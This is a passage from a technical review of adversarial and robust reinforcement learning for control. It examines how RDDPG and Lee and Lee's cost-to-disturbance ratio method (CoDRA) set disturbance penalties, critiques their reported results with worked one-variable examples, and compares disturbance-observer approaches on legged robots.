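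The new element is the rule for η, which uses a running estimate J of the discounted total of c − η²w², averaged over states from the replay buffer. After each step, the algorithm adds a small multiple of J to η. When J is positive, the cost exceeds η² times the disturbance energy, so η rises and the adversary is penalized more heavily for disturbance. When J is negative, η falls. It stops changing when J is zero, where η² equals the current ratio of cost to disturbance energy. As in the walking-robot method, this ratio is for fixed policies. Lee and Lee derive a bound on the ratio for the two trained policies, but it doesn't extend to other disturbances.

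The rule can fail when the system doesn't start from rest. In the one-number system with K = 0.5 and x(0) = 1, the controller incurs a cost of 1.67 even if the adversary does nothing. A competent adversary therefore keeps J at or above 1.67 at every η. Since J never reaches zero, η keeps rising, and the growing penalty shrinks the adversary's disturbance toward zero.

The quadrotor task in the paper avoids this because its step cost includes a constant negative term, a bonus for staying in the air. A good controller's total cost is then negative in calm conditions, and η falls until the adversary is strong enough to bring J back up to zero. In the one-number system, ignoring discounting, the adversary's best score is zero at η² = 6 with a total bonus of 2, and at η² = 5, the controller's squared gain, with a bonus of 2.5. The bonus acts like the cost target in robust satisficing, and η² becomes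 the largest excess over that target per unit of disturbance energy. Lee and Lee include the bonus to encourage stable flight and do not discuss the side effect that changing it would also change the penalty.

### How well RDDPG flew

Lee and Lee tested RDDPG on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, following three paths in random horizontal wind. The controller sets the speeds of the four motors, and during training the adversary applies a force in any direction. The cost includes errors in position and velocity, tilt, the bonus, and a large penalty for flipping over or straying 5 metres from the target. Lee and Lee compared RDDPG with DDPG, TD3, SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) over 500 episodes at each of four wind strengths. The ranges in the table span the results for the three paths.

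| Maximum wind (m/s) | Position error, RDDPG (m) | Position error, DDPG (m) | Reported "H-infinity norm", RDDPG | Reported "H-infinity norm", DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.12–0.13 | 247–300 | 570–7,874 |
| 10 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.15–0.16 | 74–113 | 186–282 |
| 15 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.23 | 41–59 | 75–87 |
| 20 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.35–0.37 | 30–140 | 77–83 |

In light wind DDPG stayed closer to the path than RDDPG, with an error of 0.13 metres against 0.17 on the first path. In the strongest wind DDPG's error nearly tripled, while RDDPG's grew by about 30%. RDDPG seems to trade nominal performance for disturbance attenuation if only position error is counted, but it had the lowest total cost of all five methods in every wind and on every path. On the first path it scored −9.20 against DDPG's −7.63 in light wind, and −5.04 against 0.18 in the strongest wind. Lee and Lee infer that DDPG kept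 close to the path by tilting sharply and oscillating, which the cost also penalises and which leaves a quadrotor vulnerable to gusts. They did not test in still air.

Whether RDDPG loses accuracy in light wind also depends on the baseline. TD3, the method RDDPG builds on, had position errors of 0.21 to 0.35 metres even in light wind. These were larger than RDDPG's, so RDDPG lost no accuracy relative to TD3.

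RDDPG had an advantage in the strong-wind comparison that was unrelated to the penalty. The four other methods trained only in random wind of up to 5 metres per second, because in Lee and Lee's experience they learned no reasonable policy in stronger wind. Winds of 10 to 20 metres per second were therefore new to them, whereas RDDPG had trained against an adversary. This suggests that an adversary with an adaptive penalty can make training harder than random wind does without preventing the method from learning. However, the comparison didn't include an adversary with a fixed penalty or no penalty, so the results can't show that adapting η helped.

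The figures that Lee and Lee report as an H-infinity norm are actually averages of the cost at each step divided by the squared wind. The true norm would not change with the wind used in the test, but these figures mostly rise as the wind weakens, because steps with almost no wind dominate the average. That probably explains why DDPG scored 7,874 on one path and 570 on another in the same light wind. Dividing total cost by total wind energy would not give a valid gain either, because RDDPG's total cost is negative in all twelve conditions and a gain cannot be negative.

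Even on this measure, RDDPG did not always perform best. On the first path in the strongest wind, it scored 140, worse than DDPG at 77 and SAC at 88.

### Who chooses the level?

All these methods need a level for the ratio. Morimoto and Doya, Han and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues chose it by hand. The two newer methods adjust it during training, but the designer still has to choose its starting value and how fast it changes. For RDDPG, the size of the bonus also matters. Lee and Lee designed their 2026 ratio objective to avoid this tuning.

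A level set by hand is a requirement, and a designer can see whether training met it. Adapting the level removes that requirement, because the level follows whatever ratio the two policies reach, and a poor controller ends up with a high η.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) identifies a further difficulty with the methods that use a constraint. A Lagrange multiplier merges the reward and the constraint into a single sum. This works in ordinary constrained problems, but with an adversary, the disturbance that hurts the reward most may differ from the one that hurts the constraint most. Suppose one disturbance leaves a reward of 2 and a safety margin of 10, a second leaves 10 and 2, and a third leaves 5 and 5. With a multiplier of 1, an adversary that minimises the sum picks the third, because its total is 10 and the others'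 is 12. The controller then trains against a margin of 5 and never against the disturbance that cuts it to 2. Han, Zhai, Long and their colleagues all trained against a single adversary, so even where the constraint was satisfied in their experiments, another disturbance may hurt it more.

*Keep on Going*, the 2025 humanoid study, argues that the attacker in a zero-sum contest may stop improving while it is still too weak, so that the controller overfits to it. The study gives the attacker its own reward for making the robot fail, and trains it to maximise that reward minus the robot's expected return.

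*Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026) is closest to Morimoto and Doya's work. Its method learns the value function of a game with a quadratic penalty on disturbances, using an attenuation level the designer sets in advance, and adds safety constraints on the state. An exact stabilising solution guarantees the gain bound, but the learned solution is only an approximation.

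*Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) applies policy optimisation to the H-infinity problem when the full state is measured. Zeroth-order methods use values of the objective instead of gradients, so they suit the H-infinity norm, which can have a kink at its minimum, as it does at K = 1 in the one-number system.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) addresses the missing guarantees most directly. It trains a neural controller together with a storage function and certifies the dissipation inequality throughout a region of states, whereas RLAC and DICARL only average it over experience. The training makes that region as large as possible. The test system was a pendulum with limited motor torque and disturbances of up to a tenth of that limit. The pendulum has only two state variables, far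 fewer than a quadrotor or a walking robot.

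## How does training on the cost-to-disturbance ratio itself work?

In 2026, Lee and Lee dropped the adjustable level that RDDPG and the walking-robot method use, and built the ratio into the training objective. They call their method cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), but in the first version of the paper, from March 2026, they called it minimax deep deterministic policy gradient (MMDDPG).

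### From one ratio to two updates

CoDRA trains two policies at once. The controller maps the state s to an action a and is trained to lower J1/J2, the ratio of discounted cost to discounted disturbance energy. The adversary maps the same state to a disturbance w and is trained to raise the ratio.

Lee and Lee work with the logarithm of the ratio. The adversary changes its parameters in the direction that increases ln J1 − ln J2, which is

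∇J1/J1 − ∇J2/J2

The controller changes its own parameters in the direction that decreases ln J1, which is the reverse of

∇J1/J1

The controller's update has no J2 term because Lee and Lee treat J2 as a property of the adversary alone.

Two critics supply the estimates. The first, Q1(s, a, w), estimates the discounted cost of taking action a under disturbance w and following both policies afterwards. The second, Q2(s, w), does the same for the squared disturbance. Each learns from its own target:

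target for Q1 = c + γQ1(s′, a′, w′)

target for Q2 = w² + γQ2(s′, w′)

Here c is the cost of the current step, s′ is the next state, and a′ and w′ are the policies' outputs in that state. If the disturbance has several components, w² is the sum of their squares. The ratio has no Bellman equation, so the algorithm learns J1 and J2 separately and combines them only when it updates the policies.

### Averages held fixed

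For each update, the algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions and averages each critic's estimates over it. Call these averages M1 for cost and M2 for disturbance energy. They stand in for J1 and J2 in the denominators:

controller: ∇Q1/(M1 + ε)

adversary: ∇Q1/(M1 + ε) − ∇Q2/(M2 + ε)

The gradients are also averages over the batch. The normalisation offset ε, which Lee and Lee set to 1, keeps the denominators away from zero.

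The algorithm treats M1 and M2 as constants when it calculates the gradients, an operation called stop-gradient. Without stop-gradient or an offset, the average of Q1 divided by itself would always be 1, so its gradient would be zero and neither policy would learn from it. Holding the denominator fixed gives ∇M1/M1 instead, which is the gradient of ln M1. The value of the training loss then no longer indicates progress, because with no offset each of its two terms would equal 1 on every batch, however good or bad the policies were.

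Dividing by a fixed batch average has a precedent in TD3+BC, from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). TD3+BC learns from recorded data and balances a high estimated return against staying close to the recorded actions. Only the return depends on the units of the reward, so the algorithm divides it by the batch average of its absolute value. Because this denominator has no offset, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the balance unchanged. The designer sets the balance through an explicit parameter α. The default is 2.5, values of 2 and 3 worked about equally well, and performance began to fall on some tasks at 1 and 4.

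CoDRA's offset, ε, is most clearly useful at the start of training, when a new critic's estimates may be close to zero and dividing by them would make the updates very large. With ε = 1 and estimates near zero, the controller's first updates are about the same size as in plain DDPG. Once the average cost estimate reaches 30, the updates are 1/31 the size of DDPG's.

### The training loop

The rest of the algorithm follows DDPG closely. In the March version, each time step goes through the following sequence:

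1. Both policies read the state and make their choices, and the algorithm adds exploration noise to each.
2. The system moves. The replay buffer stores the state, action, disturbance, cost and next state.
3. The algorithm draws 128 stored transitions at random.
4. Both critics move towards their targets.
5. Both policies move along the gradients above.
6. Slowly updated copies of all four networks, which supply the targets, move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

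Training lasts 100,000 steps, and the policies' learning rate is a tenth of the critics'. The exploration noise is correlated in time, so a random push tends to continue in the same direction for a while. Lillicrap and colleagues chose this kind of noise for DDPG because physical systems have inertia and respond little to pushes that keep changing direction.

Pinto and colleagues freeze one player while the other learns. CoDRA updates both players at every step, as does the DDPG-based version of RARL that Lee and Lee built for comparison.

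### The ratio acts through the adversary

The controller's update is the ordinary DDPG gradient divided by a positive number. For example, if the batch average cost is 4 and ε = 1, CoDRA divides every component of the gradient by 5, which shortens the step without changing its direction. RARL's controller would move in the same direction against the same adversary. If the adversary never changed, minimising ln J1 would lead to the same controllers as minimising J1.

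CoDRA changes the length of the controller's own update but not its direction, although Lee and Lee describe the update as unaltered. The change in length may affect how training proceeds, but the effect is hard to predict because the Adam optimiser rescales gradients itself. Any other benefit of the ratio has to come from the disturbances that the adversary chooses.

If we ignore the offset, the adversary gains from pushing harder only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared disturbance. Doubling every push quadruples J2, so the adversary gains only if J1 more than quadruples. By contrast, RARL's adversary gains from any increase in cost.

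Multiplying the adversary's update by M1 + ε leaves its direction unchanged and turns it into

∇Q1 − λ∇Q2, where λ = (M1 + ε)/(M2 + ε)

The adversary therefore incurs a penalty of λ per unit of disturbance energy, as in the H-infinity game, and the algorithm recalculates the penalty for every batch. RDDPG applies the penalty to both players, whereas CoDRA applies it only to the adversary.

The offset already changes this penalty. With an average cost of 4 and an average energy of 2, the ratio is 2, but λ is 5/3, or about 1.67. An extra push that adds 1.8 units of cost per unit of energy lowers the true ratio, but the adversary's update still encourages it because 1.8 is greater than λ.

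### Why the missing term helps

J2 depends on the controller because the adversary reacts to the state, and the controller influences which states the system visits. The controller's full gradient of the logarithm of the ratio would therefore be ∇J1/J1 − ∇J2/J2, as it is for the adversary. Since the controller moves against this gradient, the second term would reward it for raising J2 by provoking larger disturbances.

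The one-number system shows how badly this could go. Suppose the adversary always pushes with w = 0.1x, away from the resting point and in proportion to the state, and the controller uses u = −Kx. Every step then costs (1 + K²)x² and has a disturbance energy of 0.01x². The sum of x² cancels in the ratio, leaving

J1/J2 = (1 + K²)/0.01

The ratio falls as K falls towards zero, so the controller can lower it by doing less. With a start at x = 1 and no discounting, the lowest cost against this adversary is 1.77, at K = 0.70, where the ratio is 149. At K = 0.2 the state shrinks by only 10% per step, which gives the adversary more to react to. The cost triples to 5.47, but the disturbance energy grows more than fourfold, so the ratio drops to 104.

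CoDRA avoids this incentive by ignoring the controller's effect on J2. This approximation probably improves the method. It would be exact if the adversary played a fixed sequence of pushes regardless of the state, because then the controller could not change the disturbance energy.

The second critic makes a related approximation. It receives the state and the disturbance but not the action, although the action affects the next state and therefore the next disturbance. Its estimates average over the actions in the replay buffer, including those of earlier controllers.

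### The offset can reverse the adversary's preference

Lee and Lee do not report the analysis that follows, which applies their published formulas to simple cases. If the batch averages equal J1 and J2, the adversary's update is the gradient of

ln((J1 + ε)/(J2 + ε))

so the adversary maximises (J1 + ε)/(J2 + ε) instead of J1/J2.

Suppose the cost is b + G × E, where E is the disturbance energy, b is the cost that remains without any disturbance, and G is the cost that each unit of energy adds. The adversary's objective is then

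(b + GE + ε)/(E + ε)

With no disturbance this equals 1 + b/ε, and as E grows it approaches G. It moves steadily from the first value towards the second, so the adversary gains from more energy exactly when

G > 1 + b/ε

This condition does not include the current value of E, so an adversary that gains from pushing slightly harder will keep gaining until it reaches its force limit, and one that loses by pushing harder will reduce its force to zero.

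The one-number system with K = 1 has this form, ignoring discounting. Starting from x = 0.1, it has b = 0.02 and G = 2. With ε = 1 the threshold is 1.02, and G is well above it, so the adversary pushes harder. A designer might divide the stage cost by ten by changing its units. The best controller stays the same, but b falls to 0.002, G to 0.2 and the threshold to 1.002. G is now below the threshold, so the adversary stops pushing.

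| Disturbance energy | J1/J2 | With offset | J1/J2, cost divided by 10 | With offset, cost divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.02 | infinite | 1.002 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.4 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 0.202 | 0.601 |
| 10 | 2.002 | 1.91 | 0.2002 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 2.0002 | 1.99 | 0.20002 | 0.208 |

Without an offset, the adversary would do better by stopping, in either set of units. In the original units, the offset makes staying active the better choice, which may be one reason the method works at all. But this effect depends on the units the designer happens to use for the cost.

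CoDRA's adversary also gains less from each extra unit of energy as it pushes harder. In the original units, the logarithm of its objective rises at a rate of 0.96 per unit of energy when there is no disturbance, 0.16 at an energy of 1 and 0.004 at an energy of 10. In RARL, an extra unit adds 2 to the adversary's objective at any energy. CoDRA's adversary still ends up at its force limit in this example.

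### A trade-off parameter after all

In the example, ε behaves like an auxiliary trade-off parameter, although Lee and Lee present the method as needing neither such a parameter nor a disturbance penalty. The adversary pushes only if ε is above 0.02. At ε = 0.01, the threshold is 3, which is higher than G, so the adversary stops. When ε is close to zero, the adversary maximises the pure ratio. When ε is very large, its update is proportional to ∇J1 − ∇J2, which is the H-infinity game with a fixed penalty weight of 1.

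Changing ε cannot rescue the version with the smaller cost. The threshold 1 + b/ε is never below 1, and G is only 0.2. The difficulty is that CoDRA adds the same number to a cost and to a squared disturbance, which are different kinds of quantity. With separate offsets, ε1 for the cost and ε2 for the energy, the condition becomes

G > (b + ε1)/ε2

Dividing the cost by ten does no harm if the designer also divides ε1 by ten. When b is small, the threshold is roughly ε1/ε2, which serves as η². Setting both offsets to 1 therefore sets the attenuation level to about 1. In this simple case, the adversary attacks only controllers whose squared gain is above 1. Every controller for the one-number system has a squared gain of at least 2, so the adversary attacks them all. Dividing the cost by ten while leaving both offsets at 1 lowers the squared gain to 0.36 at K = 0.618 and 0.2 at K = 1, so the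 adversary attacks neither controller.

The units of the disturbance matter in the same way. Halving the numbers that represent the same physical pushes divides their energy by four and multiplies G by four. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant push of 0.1 has a discounted energy of 1, the same as the offset, so the offset is the larger term in the denominator for weaker pushes and the smaller term for stronger ones. Both cases were possible in the March experiments, where each component of the disturbance could range from −1 to 1 on one task and from −0.5 to 0.5 on the other.

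Adding a constant to the cost may remove the adversary's incentive to push, even though neither player can influence that constant. Adding 0.01 to every step's cost adds 1 to the discounted total. In the example, b rises from 0.02 to 1.02, the threshold rises to 2.02, and the adversary no longer gains from pushing. The same constant would not affect ordinary cost minimisation over episodes of fixed length. The bonus for staying in the air affected RDDPG's penalty in a similar, hidden way.

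Plain DDPG is also sensitive to the units of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports that researchers often multiply rewards by a constant such as 0.1 to improve DDPG's results. It suggests that this sensitivity comes from using deep networks and gradient-based training, because normalising the networks' layers changes the effect of rescaling. In DDPG, rescaling the reward makes a policy easier or harder to learn but does not change which policy is best. In CoDRA, it also changes which disturbances are best for the adversary.

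### When the cost levels off

When the cost grows in proportion to the disturbance's energy, the adversary does best with either the weakest or the strongest push available. When the cost levels off, as it does once the pole has toppled, the offset can make a moderate push the best choice.

Suppose the cost is 10 × (1 − e^(−E)), which rises quickly at first and levels off at 10. The pure ratio is largest for the weakest disturbances. With ε = 1, the adversary's objective peaks at an energy of about 1.0, where the cost is 63% of its maximum. Long, Yu and colleagues wanted their disturber to produce this kind of moderate push.

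Multiplying this cost by ten moves the peak only slightly, to an energy of about 1.13, but dividing it by ten moves the peak to zero, so the adversary applies no disturbance. Units therefore matter much less when costs are large compared with the offset. In Lee and Lee's pendulum tests, the trained controllers' discounted costs ranged from below 0.1 without a disturbance to more than 30 under strong pushes, so some were below the offset of 1 and others above it.

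### How far the simple cases carry over

These examples use J1 and J2 from the start of an episode, but the algorithm averages over states from the replay buffer. Many of those states follow earlier pushes, so recovering from them costs more than recovering from the starting state, which raises b. In the example with G = 2, the adversary stops gaining once b exceeds 1. A strong adversary's pushes might therefore limit its own gains to some extent, because they fill the buffer with badly disturbed states that raise b. Whether this happens in practice would depend on how quickly the buffer's contents change.

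The sharp switch between full force and none also happens only at K = 1. For other controllers, a push in the same direction as the state adds a cost proportional to its size, which outweighs the squared terms when the push is small. The adversary therefore pushes very weakly instead of stopping completely. At K = 0.5, starting from x = 0.1 with the cost divided by ten, the best single push at the first step has a size of about 0.01.

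Even if the adversary outputs zero, the algorithm still adds exploration noise to that output, which would carry the system into a wider range of states. But the first critic estimates the cost of following both policies without further noise, so the controller would learn to recover from those states at low cost only for the case where no further disturbance follows.

One could test this directly by multiplying the stage cost by ten or by a tenth, retraining, and comparing the adversaries' forces. If the offset has the effect calculated here, the forces should differ even though the task is the same. Varying ε while keeping the cost fixed would then show how much the choice of offset matters on a real task.

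### From a minimax problem to a more modest claim

In the March version, Lee and Lee presented MMDDPG as solving a saddle-point problem for J1/J2. At a saddle point, neither the controller can lower the ratio nor the adversary raise it by changing only its own policy. They supported this formulation with an analogy to H-infinity control.

The update doesn't solve that problem. The controller minimises J1 while the adversary maximises the ratio with offsets, so the game is no longer zero-sum. If training converges, it can at best reach a pair of policies where neither the controller nor the adversary can improve its own objective. Such a pair need not be a saddle point of J1/J2. For instance, against the adversary w = 0.1x, the controller with K = 0.70 has the lowest cost but could still lower the ratio by reducing K.

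The analogy with H-infinity control also has limits. J1/J2 is a fixed-policy ratio, so a low value is little evidence about the worst case. With discounting, a finite ratio does not even show that the controlled system is stable. For example, with γ = 0.99, a state that grows by 0.4% per step has a finite J1, although it becomes 54 times larger over 1,000 steps.

Lee and Lee's revision, online by September 2026, takes account of this. It describes J1/J2 as a fixed-policy ratio and claims no H-infinity guarantee. The new name drops "minimax", and the abstract now presents the method as a way to moderate the adversary's incentive, which is closer to what the update does. The method still divides by batch averages, and the paper still states that it needs no trade-off parameter, a claim the offset contradicts in the cases worked out above.

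## Does training on the ratio improve performance and robustness?

Lee and Lee tested their method twice, on different tasks. In the March 2026 version, where it was called MMDDPG, the method controlled two simulated robot arms. In the revised version, where it was renamed CoDRA, it balanced a single and a double pendulum. The method did best on the harder arm task and on the double pendulum. On the single pendulum, its average cost was higher than that of the best alternative, though the difference could be due to chance. No one else appears to have replicated either set of experiments.

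### Two robot arms

Both arm tasks run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In Reacher, a two-joint arm that moves in a plane must bring its fingertip to a random target. In Pusher, a larger arm must push a cylinder to a marked place on a table. Lee and Lee chose these tasks because the cost rises sharply when a disturbance drives the arm off course, which suits a method that compares cost with disturbance.

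They trained MMDDPG, plain DDPG, RARL and the two forms of action-robust training for 100,000 steps each, using ten random seeds per method. In the disturbance test, they applied a random force, drawn once per episode and held constant, to the fingertip in Reacher and the arm in Pusher. In the other test, they scaled the robot's joint damping and its gear coefficients, which set how much torque a motor command produces.

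On Reacher, RARL and MMDDPG both had low average costs that varied little between seeds. On Pusher, MMDDPG had the lowest average and the smallest spread, while RARL's costs were higher and much more variable. The action-robust methods did notably worse, especially on Pusher. MMDDPG's cost stayed low across the grid of gear and damping settings, while the other methods' costs fluctuated, mostly on Pusher.

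Lee and Lee credit the ratio objective and suggest that RARL's adversary became too aggressive on the longer and more complex task. That is plausible, but they did not report how large either adversary's disturbances were. MMDDPG also differs from RARL in the length of the controller's updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Repeating the experiment would also take some guesswork, because the paper's text gives Reacher two motor commands and Pusher seven, while a table gives them six and three.

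### The double pendulum

The revised version is a better experiment, with twenty seeds per method and six baselines. The March version lacked two of these baselines, domain randomisation and training with random forces instead of a learned adversary. Random-force training is an ablation, which removes the learned adversary to test how much it contributes. If random forces did as well as CoDRA, the learned adversary would be unnecessary.

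The double pendulum has a second pole on top of the first, which makes it much harder to balance. Lee and Lee applied constant forces of increasing strength, including one beyond the range used in training. CoDRA had the lowest average cost at every level. Without any force, its cost was 0.08, against 0.91 for random-force training. At a force of 4, its cost was 2.63, about half of RARL's 5.13. At a force of 6, the costs were closer, at 7.29 against 8.01, possibly because pushes that strong defeat many controllers however they were trained.

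The test applies the same force to every controller, so ranking them by cost gives the same order as ranking them by cost divided by squared force. The test therefore measures attenuation, but only for one pattern of disturbance.

In a separate test without force, Lee and Lee changed the masses. CoDRA had the lowest cost in every combination of masses but one, where its cost was 6.17 and another method's was 1.65. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. Averaged over all the combinations, CoDRA was statistically indistinguishable from random-force training. On this task, the learned adversary seems to help against forces and in undisturbed conditions, but there is no clear evidence that it helps on average when the model is wrong.

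In an older driving experiment from *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, policies trained with a learned adversary were also more robust to attacks than those trained with random perturbations.

### The single pendulum

On the easier task, CoDRA's average cost was higher than the best baseline's in all four of these comparisons. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the twenty seeds.

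| Test | CoDRA | Best baseline | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 1.91 ± 3.92 | RARL, 0.59 ± 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Constant force of 6 | 34.14 ± 22.84 | RARL, 28.48 ± 19.02 | 0.9 |
| Pole at a quarter of its mass, cart at double | 16.67 ± 20.49 | DDPG, 10.44 ± 15.94 | 1.1 |
| Average over 15 mass combinations | 6.77 ± 7.49 | Domain randomisation, 3.17 ± 3.33 | 2.0 |

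The light pole on a heavy cart was CoDRA's worst mass setting. Domain randomisation scored 11.78 there, also better than CoDRA.

The last column gives the difference between the two averages in standard errors. A standard error measures how much that difference would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds. With twenty seeds per method, researchers usually treat a difference of less than about 2.1 standard errors as possibly due to chance. All four differences are below that threshold, although the one for the average over masses is close to it.

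This doesn't show that CoDRA is as good as the baselines. In the undisturbed test, the 95% confidence interval for CoDRA's true average minus RARL's runs from −0.5 to 3.2. The costs at a force of 6 vary so much that reliably testing for a difference of this size would require more than 200 seeds per method.

The comparison is also slightly biased against CoDRA. Each row compares it with whichever of the six baselines did best on that test, and the best of six noisy averages is likely to overstate that baseline's true performance.

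CoDRA's average cost without disturbances may depend on very few runs. The cost can't be negative and its standard deviation is twice its mean, so at least one of the twenty controllers had a cost above 9. The typical CoDRA controller may therefore balance the pole about as well as RARL's, but an occasional one fails badly, which matters to a designer who trains only one controller.

### Why was the nominal cost so low?

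Robustness usually reduces performance when there is no disturbance, but on the double pendulum the method trained against an adversary also performed best without disturbance.

The result does not contradict the trade-off, which applies only to controllers that are already as good as they can be. In the one-number system, moving from K = 0.3 to K = 0.7 lowers both the nominal cost, from 2.14 to 1.64, and the squared gain, from 12.1 to 3.04. On the double pendulum, CoDRA reached an average nominal cost of 0.08, so the best possible cost is no higher than that. Random-force training ended at 0.91, at least eleven times the best possible cost. The baselines had not mastered the undisturbed task. CoDRA's adversary apparently helped its controller learn, and the trade-off might appear only if all the methods trained to their limits.

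According to Lee and Lee, CoDRA gains most where an unregulated adversary does the most harm. This fits the single pendulum, where RARL's adversary did no visible harm, so CoDRA had none to correct. It can also explain why CoDRA beat RARL on the double pendulum, but not why it beat plain DDPG and random-force training, since neither has a learned adversary.

Perhaps the adversary takes the system into states that ordinary exploration rarely reaches, and practice there also improves balance in calm conditions. Tessler and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the adversary's data from that of the robust objective in action-robust training. When the adversary's action was blended with the controller's, most of the improvement came from the robust objective, and letting the adversary act during data collection added only a little stability. When the adversary sometimes replaced the controller's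 action, both were necessary. They also found that a stronger adversary made performance worse. A similar test on CoDRA would show whether its controller benefits from the adversary's data or from training against the adversary.

Other results on nominal performance are mixed. Pinto and colleagues had already found that RARL could beat ordinary training when tested with no adversary present, but only on some tasks. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), adversarial training cut the number of successful attacks by almost half but slightly reduced how often the policy reached its goals under nominal conditions.

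*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more direct support for restraining the adversary. It continued training an already trained policy under attack. Policies trained at one constant attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Adapting the strength to preserve part of the reward gave better results both with and without attacks. The method doesn't use a cost-to-disturbance ratio, so the results support regulating the adversary in general, not CoDRA's particular way of doing it.

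### What a constant force can miss

A constant force is a weak test of robustness because it doesn't respond to the controller. In the one-number system, a constant push makes K = 1.2 look better than K = 1, with a cost of 1.69 per unit of disturbance energy instead of 2. But if the push changes direction at every step, the cost rises to 3.8 for K = 1.2 and stays at 2 for K = 1. A controller that does well at every level of constant force may therefore have a worse gain than other controllers.

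A stronger test is to train a new adversary against the finished controller, as Long, Yu and colleagues did with their walking robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* evaluates its policies the same way, including RARL's. The results can vary widely. On one task, RARL's return averaged 153 across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 112.

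Such adversaries can make a robot unsafe with modest forces. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot against a trained adversary that chose where and in which direction to push it, with at most 50 newtons of force. The robot stayed safe in only 16% of trials with its ordinary walking policy, but in all 50 trials with a learned safety filter that overrode dangerous actions.

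Lee and Lee did not run this kind of test in either version. CoDRA's controller trains against an adversary whose objective discourages large disturbances, so it may have encountered fewer extreme attacks than RARL's controller. It is not known whether this makes it more vulnerable to an unrestrained attacker. Training one new adversary against each trained controller would help answer this.

### The comparisons still missing

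Neither version compares the ratio with a penalty or a constraint, although the ratio was meant to improve on those methods. Lee and Lee could have compared it with their own RDDPG or with DICARL, which Zhai and colleagues had already tested on both kinds of pendulum.

Running CoDRA's own code with several fixed penalty weights, instead of one recalculated for every batch, would be an even simpler comparison and the most informative one. If one fixed weight did as well as the recalculated weight on both pendulums, most of the benefit would come from having a penalty at all. If each task needed a different fixed weight, training on the ratio would have saved some tuning.

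The two versions also have no tasks in common, so the revision neither confirms nor withdraws the claim about Pusher, and the results don't show how domain randomisation or random forces would have performed on the arms. Four small simulated tasks are few for a general claim about robust control, especially since the method did best on two, roughly tied with RARL on one and showed no advantage on the other.

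*RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark that implements many robust methods in a common form, could make further tests easier. It trains RARL with PPO or TRPO, and domain randomisation with PPO or SAC. Lee and Lee built their baselines on DDPG, so their figures are not directly comparable with the library's. Implementing CoDRA with PPO, TRPO or SAC would show whether its benefits depend on DDPG.

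### How legged robots resist disturbances in 2026

Several recent projects on walking robots resist disturbances without a ratio or a learned adversary. Many use a disturbance observer, an algorithm that estimates the disturbance while the robot moves. It compares the motion a physical model predicts with the motion the sensors measure, and attributes the difference to an outside force or a model error. The controller can then counteract the estimated disturbance.

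The one-number system shows what an observer can gain and lose. After each step the controller knows the old state, its own action and the new state, so it can work out the last push exactly. Suppose it uses K = 0.5 and also subtracts that last push from its next action:

u(t) = −0.5x(t) − w(t − 1)

Under a constant push, the last push predicts the next one perfectly, so the state returns to zero and the cost per unit of disturbance energy falls from 5 to 1. If the push changes direction at every step, the prediction is always wrong and this cost rises from 0.56 to 4.56. Under independent random noise, the nominal cost rises from 1.67 to 3.67. The squared gain falls only from 5 to 4.56. Observers therefore suit disturbances that persist, such as a heavy load, and a practical observer averages over time so that it doesn't react to every jolt.

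The four-legged robot in *PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind RLAC) faced mostly disturbances of this persistent kind. Its observer combines payloads, weak motors, outside forces and model errors into one disturbance torque per joint. The estimate moves towards the true value at a rate proportional to the remaining error. If the disturbance is constant, the error dies away. If the disturbance changes at a limited rate, the error settles below that limit divided by the observer's gain. Contact forces at the feet change too fast for this method, so PACE calculates them separately, using the joint and motion sensors.

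PACE subtracts the estimate from the motor torques and also gives it to the learned policy as an input. It does both during training as well as afterwards, so the policy learns to walk with the correction in place. In eleven simulated conditions with added loads, a shifted centre of mass or weakened motors, PACE's average error in following a commanded speed was 57% lower than that of a standard learned policy and 33% lower than that of a version that only corrected the torques. None of these conditions used the unmodified robot, so they don't measure nominal performance.

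The robot also recovered quickly from a sideways push of 80 newtons that lasted 0.48 seconds. After the push ended, recovery took 72 milliseconds with PACE, 144 with the torque-only version and 204 with the standard policy. The observer can't fully account for this speed, because with its gain of 1 it would have captured only about 38% of a constant disturbance by the end of the push. Han and colleagues likewise credit both the policy and the observer.

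On the real robot, the standard policy could carry 7.5 kilograms, the torque-only version 11 and full PACE 11.5, which is nearly the robot's own weight. Training had included at most 3 kilograms of added mass. PACE also stepped down 16 centimetres in all five attempts, while the torque-only version failed every time. On large rocks, PACE succeeded in three of five attempts and the torque-only version in four, but that is too few trials to show which is better.

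Observers also help two-legged robots. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) only passes the disturbance estimate to the policy, which learns how to respond. Training follows a curriculum in which the humanoid first learns to walk undisturbed, then faces growing forces of up to 40 newtons on its torso. The comparison policy had the same network design and training but no disturbance estimate, which isolates the observer's contribution better than Lee and Lee's comparisons isolate the ratio's. In simulated tests with forces of up to 60 newtons, the policy with the estimate followed its commands more accurately and drifted less. With a 4-kilogram weight in one hand, the real robot leaned away from the load, although it had never trained with one that heavy.

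Lyu and colleagues note that their observer responds late to sudden pushes and impacts, and that treating all disturbances as one signal can make the policy somewhat conservative. The one-number system shows the same weakness under an alternating push.

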